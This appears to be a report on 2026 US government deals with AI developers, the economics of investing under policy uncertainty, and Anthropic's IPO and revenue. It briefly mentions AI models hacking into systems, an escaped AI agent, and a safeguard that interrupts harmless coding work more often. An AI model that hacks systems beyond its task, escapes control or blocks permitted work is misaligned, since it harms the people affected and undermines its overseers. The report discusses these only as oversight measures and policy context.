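The companies charged little in order to win federal customers. Federal employees who get used to one product may want to keep it when the price goes up, and having the government as a customer reassures private buyers. Agencies got to try several products cheaply, but they can't predict the cost of renewal from a low introductory price.

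These deals commit the government to very little. The General Services Administration dropped Anthropic less than seven months after announcing the offer. An agency that has paid a dollar loses no money by leaving, though employees who have built their work around the tool lose time. A large prepaid purchase would have protected Anthropic better, because the government would have lost money by cancelling it.

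### Shares in Intel

Intel had won federal grants for chip factories under Biden without giving up any shares. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned that support into a 9.9 per cent stake at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware. The stake cost $8.9 billion.

Intel describes the government as a passive owner. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also gave up its rights to reclaim, or share the profits from, $2.2 billion it had already paid. This gave Intel some certainty about its funding. But two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, so the deal also relieved pressure that the president had created.

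Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent since the deal, during a broad rally in chip stocks. That would make the stake worth more than $40 billion.

Other federal stakes have come with different terms. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to grant about $2 billion to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares. US Steel gave the government a "golden share", which carries a veto over plant closures and certain other decisions (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). A golden share in an AI developer could affect the company far more than a passive holding of 5 or 10 per cent, since officials might use it to block a product launch or the sale of a data centre.

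### Proposed stakes in AI developers

Altman had been suggesting a government stake in OpenAI since early 2025. The idea became public in June 2026, the same week Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake in big AI companies. Sanders wanted the companies to give the government half their shares, through a tax paid in stock, and seats on their boards, according to The Financial Express. David Sacks warned against nationalisation and called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

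Trump was more receptive, telling reporters on 5 June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner of the companies. Under the plan then being discussed, OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund that might pay dividends to households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

By July, OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, which would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a proposal for the leading American developers to put 5 per cent each into one fund, modelled on the fund that pays Alaskans a dividend from oil. It was unclear whether the other developers wanted to take part. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House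 Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

The talks became news six days after OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman had first made the suggestion more than a year earlier, so the dates don't support the view that the limited launch prompted the offer. The timing still made the offer look like an attempt to gain goodwill, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

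The Intel deal used money and authority from the CHIPS Act of 2022, but Axios expected that a deal with AI developers would need a new act of Congress. By early December 2026, there was no public report that the government had taken a stake in any frontier AI developer.

### Safety arrangements that officials have not disclosed

CAISI has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it had "renegotiated" them to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies therefore had to agree to testing terms again after the administration changed.

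On 4 August, White House staff met developers to go through the unpublished framework for reviewing models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House did not announce any agreements after the meeting, so outsiders cannot tell whether each company promised something specific or only heard how the reviews would work. Tucker reported that, around the same time, technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts, which makes it hard to judge how voluntary the arrangement was.

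Smaller developers were unhappy about being left out. According to Nolan (2026), critics warned that Washington might be quietly deciding "who gets a head start in the AI race". A newcomer may not learn what officials will ask for until its model is finished.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September was unusual because six companies accepted the same text. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to other developers' models, did not sign.

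The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
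2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work, receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later.

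The clause on hacking responds to the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Other parts are less new. In a report carried by CP24 as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the Associated Press noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the companies would police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The companies do have some reason to police each other, because a serious accident at one developer could damage public trust in all of them. But much of the harm from an escaped AI agent falls on whoever it hacks, and none of the accord's four steps lets one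 signatory inspect another's controls.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### What happened after the signing

Trump said at the signing that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The members named so far are government officials. Trump said the group would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups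 and critical infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October and told developers to report incidents. Although the arrangement is voluntary, the task force warned in strong terms that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026).

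One of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it might face a similar case, though this is untested.

Another vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote that he doubted Anthropic would leave its software running during an operation. Anthropic now has to discuss its safety controls with a group he helps run, while it contests the Pentagon's designation in court.

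The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, nine weeks after it was signed. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and to announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said each company would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

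It is a little awkward that the companies must hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. Early hiring could be useful if the auditors help to improve the standards. But each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, so a clean audit might mean something different at each of the six companies. The accord does not yet provide for common published rules or a regulator to oversee the auditors, as exist for financial audits.

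### Whether deals make policy more predictable

Supporters of deal-making can point to its speed. OpenAI and the Pentagon settled the use of AI on classified networks in a fraction of the time a regulation would take, and Trump collected six companies' signatures on an accord in a day. In both cases, though, the parties left important terms for later, so the companies had agreements before they knew everything the agreements required. OpenAI had to amend its contract within days, and the accord's signatories spent two months without a deadline.

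Deals can also be tailored to each company. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement suits a developer that wants to keep updating its models and filters, but would make little sense for a company that publishes its weights. Intel needed cash for factories more than it needed legal protection. General rules handle such differences badly, which is probably the best argument for bargaining. The argument applies mainly when the government is buying or investing. It is weaker for safety reviews, where developers of similar models need answers to much the same questions.

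Supporters also expect a government to treat a company more carefully if it owns shares in that company. Prospect warns that a state with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong incentive to make sure the companies succeed. That incentive might protect a developer from an arbitrary order, but it could also make officials slow to restrict a dangerous model.

A 5 per cent stake might affect the government's decisions less than people expect. Suppose the government had owned that much of Anthropic in June, when the company was worth about $965 billion, and Commerce's order had cut its value by 2 per cent. The government would have lost just under $1 billion on paper, which is unlikely to deter an official who thinks a foreign intelligence service is using the model. A common fund with shares in several AI companies would weaken the incentive further, because if Anthropic's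 customers moved to OpenAI, the fund would recover part of its loss through its OpenAI shares. The fund would give the government an interest in the industry's success but little reason to treat any one company fairly.

The president may already have a stronger interest without owning anything. Basu (2026) argues in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that Trump and the companies have tied their fortunes together so closely that neither could disown a failure. But that interest depends on who is president, so it is a poor basis for planning a data centre that will run for 15 years.

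Opponents object first that terms differ between rivals. The Pentagon contracts support this objection. OpenAI got negotiated limits while Anthropic got an ultimatum, and Altman asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. The nominal prices also differed, but only by cents. The accord is a clear exception because its four requests are the same for every signatory, including a company that was suing the government.

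There is also fairly strong evidence that officials can reopen a deal. They renegotiated CAISI's 2024 agreements, demanded equity in return for grants Intel had already won, and raised the government's share of Nvidia's chip revenue from China within four months. Reopening a deal can help the company, as it did when OpenAI won tighter language on surveillance. Private customers also make new demands, but a supplier can usually refuse them without worrying that the customer controls its export licences.

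It is harder to establish whether deals reward closeness to officials. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI later got its classified contract but still faced the limits on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic joined the accord despite its quarrel with the administration. The evidence that access matters is better than the evidence that donations do. The large developers saw the review framework and could comment on it, while small ones had to guess.

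Intel's deal would be the hardest of these for officials to undo. Money and shares have changed hands, a statute authorizes the grants, and Intel could sue if the government broke its written promises. OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives it some of the same protection, but only for work the Pentagon chooses to order. The accord gives developers the least protection, although Trump called it "a form of protection". Its four steps are all duties for the companies, and a developer that completes them all has no assurance that Commerce will not interfere with its next model.

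## How policy uncertainty affects investment

A developer with no assurance about its next model must still decide, years ahead, whether to build the data centre that will run it. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1980s and have shown that uncertainty can lead a company to postpone a project it expects to be profitable, even when its managers are not risk-averse. The size of the effect in practice is much harder to establish, and strong competition can cancel it.

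### Why waiting can pay

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) gave an early version of the argument. When a company can't undo a project, it has to weigh the earlier earnings from committing now against what it could learn by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the theory in a textbook. They compare the opportunity to invest in a project to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. Economists call what a firm gains by keeping this choice open the option value of waiting.

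Suppose a data centre costs 100. If the developer can keep selling its models freely, the centre will be worth 150. If the government restricts those sales, it will be worth only 60. Each outcome is equally likely, and the company will know which it faces in a year. Building now is worth, on average,

0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 5.

If the company waits a year and builds only if sales stay legal, it can expect

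0.5 × (150 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 22.7.

The 1.1 allows for 10 per cent interest, since a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. The company should wait, even though building now would make money on average, because waiting lets it avoid paying 100 for a data centre worth 60.

A project that only covers its costs may not be worth starting yet. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) studies projects whose value and cost both change unpredictably. It finds that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

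Bernanke (1980), the working-paper version of the argument, reduces it to the rule that a company should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that investing is a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, the company has a 50 per cent chance of losing 40, an expected loss of about 18.2 in present value. Delay costs it only about 0.5, because it receives an expected profit of 5 one year later.

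Good news therefore affects the decision to wait much less than bad news does. If the centre's value when sales stay legal rises from 150 to 170, the value of building now rises from 5 to 15, but the advantage of waiting falls only from 17.7 to 16.8. A very promising project can still be worth postponing if the company might soon learn that building it would be a mistake.

Waiting also helps only if the company will learn something. If it would know no more in a year than it does today, it should build now, because waiting would only lower the expected value from 5 to 4.5. Bernanke concludes that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision.

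A company has reason to delay investment until a court rules or a 120-day review ends. It has much less reason to wait when officials can restrict a model at any time, because it can learn little about the next decision from the last one. Improvised policy of this kind may therefore delay investment less than a pending rule does. It can still do harm by lowering the company's expected earnings, and if the expected loss is large enough, the company will not build at all.

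Uncertainty can also delay a company that is sure it wants to build but does not know what to build. Bernanke imagined an energy-importing country just after exporters form a cartel that may not last. Machines that use a lot of energy are the better investment if the cartel collapses, and energy-saving machines are better if it survives. Investors may buy neither for a while, even though either would earn more than idle money. When the cartel starts to look permanent, they rush to buy energy-saving machines. Higher profits can even cause such a pause if they also widen the gap in returns between the right choice and the wrong one. An AI developer choosing between sites at home and abroad could be in a similar position while the US government is rewriting its export rules.

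Such a pause does not necessarily leave a country with less equipment in the end. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999) shows that firms unable to reverse their investments may own either more or less capital in the long run than firms that can. Irreversibility makes them more cautious about buying, but it also leaves them holding what they bought when demand falls.

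### When rivals will not wait

The example assumed that the data centre would be just as good an investment a year later. In a race, rivals may by then have taken the best customers. Let *G* be what the centre is worth after a year's delay if sales stay legal. Building now is better when

0.5 × (*G* − 100) / 1.1 < 5, which means *G* < 111.

If a year's delay lets rivals cut the good outcome by more than about a quarter, from 150 to below 111, the company should build immediately. The risk of a restriction hasn't changed, but delay now costs more than the mistake it might prevent.

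The same calculation gives the highest risk of a restriction at which the company should still build at once.

| Value after a year's delay if sales stay legal | Build at once if the chance of a restriction is below |
|---|---|
| 150 (rivals take nothing) | 10% |
| 130 | 36% |
| 111 | 50% |
| 100 or less | 56% |

Without rivals, even a modest chance of a restriction makes the company wait. If waiting would destroy the whole profit, the company builds unless the chance is above 56 per cent, because above that level it would lose money on average. A race can therefore remove the delay that uncertainty causes, but the company still bears the loss if the restriction comes.

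How much a company loses by waiting depends on what it expects others to do. If every developer paused until the rules were clear, none would lose customers to the others. But each has a reason to go ahead if it thinks the rest will, and foreign rivals may not face the same restriction.

In the most extreme kind of race, a company must start now or never. *Corporate Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a research review by Campello and Kankanhalli (2022), makes this assumption about research projects such as a race to patent an invention. It also assumes that the company can pay for one stage and abandon the project if the results are poor. Under these conditions, more uncertainty increases research spending, because the possible gains grow while the company can limit its losses.

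Developing an AI model has some of these features. A developer can run small experiments before a large training run, and it can test a finished model before paying to offer it to millions of people. A data centre is closer to the ordinary case, since the company can't recover most of the money once it has built one. But Campello and Kankanhalli note that theories that allow for long construction times also often predict that uncertainty will increase investment. A company that waits for the rules to become clear may then need years to build, and miss much of the market if the rules turn out to be favourable.

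### What studies of companies have found

The most widely used measure of policy uncertainty comes from *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016). They counted articles in ten leading American newspapers that mentioned uncertainty, the economy and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House". They adjusted for the number of articles each paper published and set the average for 1985 to 2009 at 100. To check the index, they had trained students read 12,000 articles. An index built from the students' judgements moved closely with the automated one.

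The index seems to measure more than the amount of political news. It did not rise sharply during the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, because fewer than 2 per cent of the more than 8,000 articles about them mentioned uncertainty.

Baker and colleagues then found, in data on about 21,600 American companies from 1985 to 2012, that those most dependent on federal purchases cut investment most when the index rose. The index more than doubled between 2006 and 2012. For a company that sold a quarter of its output to the government, a rise of that size went with a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, or about a sixth of the typical rate of 4.2 per cent. Sales did not fall by a statistically significant amount, which fits the theory, because a company that postpones a new factory can keep using its old ones.

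The results differed by industry. Health care and financial companies invested less when newspapers reported more uncertainty about policy in their own field. Defence companies' investment was not linked to uncertainty about national security, perhaps because the wars and terrorist attacks that raise this uncertainty also bring them orders.

Baker and colleagues found that a rise in the index as large as the actual one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 is followed by a fall of about 6 per cent in total investment in the economy.

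Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, examined which firms cut back. They used a version of the same index that also covered expiring tax provisions and disagreement among forecasters. Szudejko (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*, reports that their data included 10,278 American firms from 1987 to 2013. When policy uncertainty doubled, firms' quarterly investment rates fell by about 8.7 per cent on average. The effect was stronger for firms whose investments were hard to reverse and for firms that depended on government spending, as the theory predicts.

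Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) reports that the effect of policy uncertainty on investment grew for four or five quarters and could persist for eight, after which firms caught up on postponed projects. Gulen estimated that such uncertainty might explain almost a third of the 32 per cent fall in corporate investment around the 2008 financial crisis.

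Elections give researchers a different way to study the problem, because companies know roughly when the uncertainty will end. *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) covered 248 national elections in 48 countries between 1980 and 2005. It found that companies invested 4.8 per cent less in election years than in other years, after allowing for growth opportunities and economic conditions. Investment partly recovered after the vote.

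Handley and Limao argue in *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty* that a company which must spend heavily to enter a foreign market may hold back if tariffs could rise later. A trade agreement can therefore be valuable to exporters even when tariffs are already low or zero, because it makes a later increase less likely. Economists call this a credible commitment, a promise that firms can rely on because breaking it would be unlawful or would hurt the government that made it. An AI developer might similarly value a binding limit on export controls even when none of its models is restricted.

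A newspaper index or a national election is the same for every company, but political risk can differ widely between companies. Hassan and colleagues (2019) measured each company's political risk by the share of its earnings calls spent discussing such risks. Companies with more political risk invested less and lobbied more. The lobbying result somewhat supports the claim that unpredictable policy makes AI developers court officials.

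Annual reports offer a similar measure, because American companies usually list the most important risks first. Baker and colleagues found that the first policy risk appeared 25 per cent of the way through the average risk section in 2005, but only 17 per cent of the way through by 2013.

### Telling uncertainty from bad news

The threat of a restriction makes profits harder to predict and also lowers them on average. In the data-centre example, a company sure of free sales would earn 50, while a 50 per cent risk of a restriction cuts the expected profit to 5. The lower profit alone would not justify waiting, because a company certain to earn 5 would see its gain fall to about 4.5 if it delayed. Waiting is worthwhile under uncertainty because the company may learn whether the centre will be worth 150 or 60 before it builds.

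When a company postpones a project, researchers cannot easily tell from the delay alone whether it is waiting for information or has become more pessimistic. Recessions make this harder because they reduce investment and also lead governments to consider new policies and newspapers to write about those policies.

The election studies deal with this fairly well. Many countries hold elections on fixed dates, so a government cannot choose a year when the economy is strong, and Julio and Yook found the same pattern in those countries. The pattern also appeared in elections that turned out to be close, though a weak economy can itself make an election close. A later study of American governors by Jens (2017), described by Campello and Kankanhalli, avoids much of this problem by using term limits, which force a governor out and make the race more open whatever the state of the economy.

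Baker and colleagues compared companies with each other in the same period, so a recession that hit all of them equally could not explain the result. They also allowed for changes in federal purchases, since a contractor that expects fewer orders has a reason to invest less even without policy uncertainty.

Their results for the whole economy are weaker. When they accounted for consumer confidence, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by a third to a half. They accept that policy uncertainty may cause a downturn, may worsen one that began for another reason, or may only be a sign of bad news that their other data missed. They think the last explanation is hard to reconcile with their company results.

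In *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Karolyi writes that Gulen and Ion still found a link between policy uncertainty and investment after adding many controls for general economic uncertainty. Karolyi, who edited the journal that published their study, notes that the link also held outside election years.

The most serious challenge comes from *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty* (Akey, Julio and Liu, 2023), one of whose authors also worked on the election study. The paper examines twelve text-based measures of uncertainty, including the newspaper index. It uses past data on wages, prices, employment, output and consumer confidence to predict each measure, and separates the predictable part from the rest. Past economic conditions explained more than half of the changes in most of the measures.

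Only the predictable part of the uncertainty measures was negatively linked to corporate investment. The unpredictable part still rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the fight over the federal debt ceiling, but it had no effect on investment in most tests. In the same study, economic shocks predicted later rises in the uncertainty measures, while shocks to the measures did not predict later changes in the economy.

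Akey and colleagues do not conclude that policy uncertainty is harmless. The part of measured policy uncertainty that they can predict from economic conditions may include real uncertainty about policy, and their method cannot separate the two. Still, their result is a good reason to distrust the estimate that policy uncertainty caused almost a third of the fall in investment around 2008. The evidence from elections is more convincing because it does not rely on counting words in newspapers.

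Campello and Kankanhalli suggest looking at several company decisions together, because bad news and uncertainty should affect them differently.

| Decision | When expected profits fall | When uncertainty rises |
|---|---|---|
| Buying new buildings and equipment | Less | Less |
| Selling or closing existing ones | More | Less |
| Starting research projects | Less | More |

Campello and his co-authors found that American companies cut investment, sold fewer assets and spent more on research after Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. This fits the behavior of companies waiting for information, which hold on to what they have because selling, like investing, may be hard to undo. Companies that expect lower profits have good reason to sell assets and cut research instead.

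The same test could help explain AI developers' investment decisions. If a developer stopped building data centres but kept its existing ones and expanded its research, uncertainty would be a more likely explanation than pessimism. The test would be less reliable during an AI boom, when companies have strong commercial reasons to expand research regardless of federal policy.

### What carries over to AI developers

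These studies describe averages across thousands of companies, using data from before the AI boom. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so one chief executive's decisions could matter more than those averages.

Dependence on government sales is a poor guide to how most of these developers react to policy uncertainty, although it is one of the best predictors for companies in general. By May 2026, for example, Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth less than 0.5% of its run-rate revenue. For a company with so little exposure, Baker and colleagues' estimate implies that even the large rise in uncertainty between 2006 and 2012 would have lowered the investment rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. But that calculation leaves out the main risk to a developer, that the government will stop it from selling to everyone else. Banks are a better comparison because they sell little to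 the government but are heavily regulated. They invested less when uncertainty about financial regulation rose, though the effect was much smaller than the one for health care companies.

Fast growth should also weaken the effect, because delay is more expensive in a growing market. Any effect that remains is hard to see when investment is rising quickly. Suppose a developer would have increased its investment by 60 per cent in a year, but policy uncertainty doubled. If Gulen and Ion's average estimate applied, investment would still rise by about 46 per cent. Rapid growth in spending therefore does not prove that uncertainty had no effect.

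Improving technology also gives AI companies a reason to delay investment. In 1980 Bernanke asked whether a firm should buy current computers or wait for cheaper, better ones. Similarly, a developer that postpones a chip order may be waiting for Nvidia's next product rather than a new federal rule.

The case for waiting depends heavily on whether a developer could rent out or sell a data centre it no longer needed. In the worked example, the company should build immediately if it could recover more than about 95 of the 100 it spent. That is a demanding condition, but recovering less would still make building now more attractive. If the company could recover 90, building now would be worth 20, close to the 22.7 it would get by waiting.

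The resale price depends on whom the government restricts. Bernanke notes that a second-hand market does not help much when the same news is bad for every possible buyer. If the government restricted the whole industry, all the developers would be trying to sell data centres at once. If Commerce restricted only Anthropic, as it did in June 2026, rivals might buy Anthropic's machines to serve the customers it had lost. Case-by-case policy may therefore deter less construction across the industry than a threat to everyone, even if it frightens the company that officials single out. This advantage is smaller for equipment with only one market, like the H20 chips that Nvidia made for China.

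Subsidies are an expensive way to persuade companies to invest now instead of waiting. In the example, a grant available only this year would have to cover almost 18 per cent of the cost for the company to build now. If the grant were also available next year, it would have to cover about 33 per cent, because the company could wait and still collect it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* concludes that stability and credibility may encourage investment more than tax incentives or interest rates do. By that reasoning, the AI Action Plan's help with permits and land may encourage less construction than a firm limit on later restrictions would.

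A government could also end the wait by deciding sooner, without promising to be lenient. If officials told the company today that sales would stay legal, it would build at once and earn 50. If they told it today that a restriction was coming, it would keep its 100.

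## What AI developers, investors and customers did

Federal officials restricted Anthropic more than any other AI developer in 2026, so any effect of unpredictable policy on investment should be easiest to see there. Yet the company raised a record sum that year and committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. The evidence of harm is weaker, and much of it consists of Anthropic's own warnings to investors and predictions analysts made during the June restrictions.

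### Funding and the share sale

In late May, three months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. This put the company ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The investors knew about the Pentagon's designation, but the Commerce Department had not yet restricted any model.

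Roytburg questioned whether Anthropic's valuation fully reflected the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, said "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk" and thought investors should have expected the government to step in.

Investors had five months to think about this before they could buy shares on the stock market. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes this as a fully diluted figure, meaning it includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees.

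Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares itself, and existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The company therefore received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion total, before fees. That total was a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Nvidia had lost billions of dollars in sales because of a sudden change in export policy, so it is very unlikely to have overlooked the risk. But it also sells chips to AI developers and gains when they have more to spend.

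The shares briefly passed $111 on their first day and closed just over $97. American share indexes hit seven-month lows at the time (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower company value than the $1.5 trillion, probably because it counts only shares already issued.

Some people had expected $2 trillion. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points to causes for the gap other than political risk. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal, investors were worried about the industry's debts, and opponents of data centres had done well in the midterms.

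A high price does not prove that investors ignored the government either. Suppose they saw a 10 per cent chance of a federal action that would halve Anthropic's value. They would have valued the company 5 per cent lower than otherwise, a discount of about $79 billion at this valuation, and nobody could have seen it in the price. The discount would have cost existing shareholders a lot but hardly affected the company's plans, because Anthropic could have raised the same amount by selling about 48 million more shares, or roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of the company.

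### Revenue during the disputes

Anthropic's sales had been growing fast for years. Inter Capital, an investment site, puts its run-rate revenue at roughly $87 million in January 2024. In the first nine months of 2026, the company took in $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

The quarterly figures come from the amended share-sale filing of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

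| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Operating result | Federal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Not given | Loss of $1.7 billion | Trump's ban and the Pentagon's designation |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million | Commerce's restrictions, from 12 June |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million | D.C. Circuit upholds one designation |

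Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, but the company could still have lost the business it described to the D.C. Circuit. If it lost $3 billion over the nine months, for example, its revenue would have grown 14.5-fold without that loss rather than 13.3-fold, and nobody could detect the difference from the totals.

The third-quarter results are closer to what a critic of the government would predict. The revenue growth rate fell sharply just after the June restrictions, and revenue also rose by fewer dollars than in the second quarter. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to the products. Users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive, and Fable had problems with data retention. Demand may also dip in the summer. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the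 third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

These explanations are partly connected to federal policy. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic added a safeguard that interrupts harmless coding work more often, and some customers may have preferred a rival for that reason. Complaints about the product could therefore stem partly from the June order.

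The direct cost of the shutdown was probably small. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. Assuming Fable 5 would have added 10 per cent to that, 18 days without it cost about $230 million, or 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue. The loss could be a few times higher or lower, because the model had been on sale for only three days and nobody knows how popular it would have become. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* adds that two run-rate figures taken months apart cannot isolate the effect of such a short suspension.

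Federal policy had little to do with Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter. The company attributed the loss primarily to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion accounting charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

### Spending on computing power

Anthropic has signed long contracts, which a company frightened by policy should be reluctant to do. It told investors in November that its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz had put the figure at roughly $800 billion from the first version of the filing. Rijo reports that the contracts run for about two decades. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need 13 years of revenue to cover them.

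Some of these contracts may date from before the disputes, and the totals are commitments rather than money spent. But the company was still adding to its commitments in the autumn. The portion for Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October and November filings.

Anthropic seems to have rented computers for short periods because it didn't have enough machines, not because it was waiting to see what the government did next. It paid significantly more for this short-term capacity than for capacity under multi-year contracts. The theory of waiting implies that a developer waiting on the government would also accept a higher price, so that it could walk away. But Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as this becomes available, which would commit it further.

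Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. That is enough to absorb some mistakes, but it is only about a sixth of the company's commitments, so Anthropic still depends on being able to sell its models for many years.

The largest technology companies kept spending too. Around the start of June, after the Pentagon's designation but before Commerce's order, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. For the period after the order, Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of what the whole industry was buying. It was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, compared with the $108 billion Nvidia had forecast in August.

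### What Anthropic told investors about the government

Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its S-1, so lawyers tend to include almost anything plausible. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is 69,800 words long, more than four times as long as the one in Meta's filing. *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) points out that companies routinely warn about changes in policy, particularly if they sell to the government.

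Anthropic's warnings deserve more attention than most because several concern events that had already happened. Reuters saw the company's prospectus in early October, before it was public, and Business Standard carried the Reuters report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's ban and the Pentagon's designation. It also said the government could again impose restrictions like those of June.

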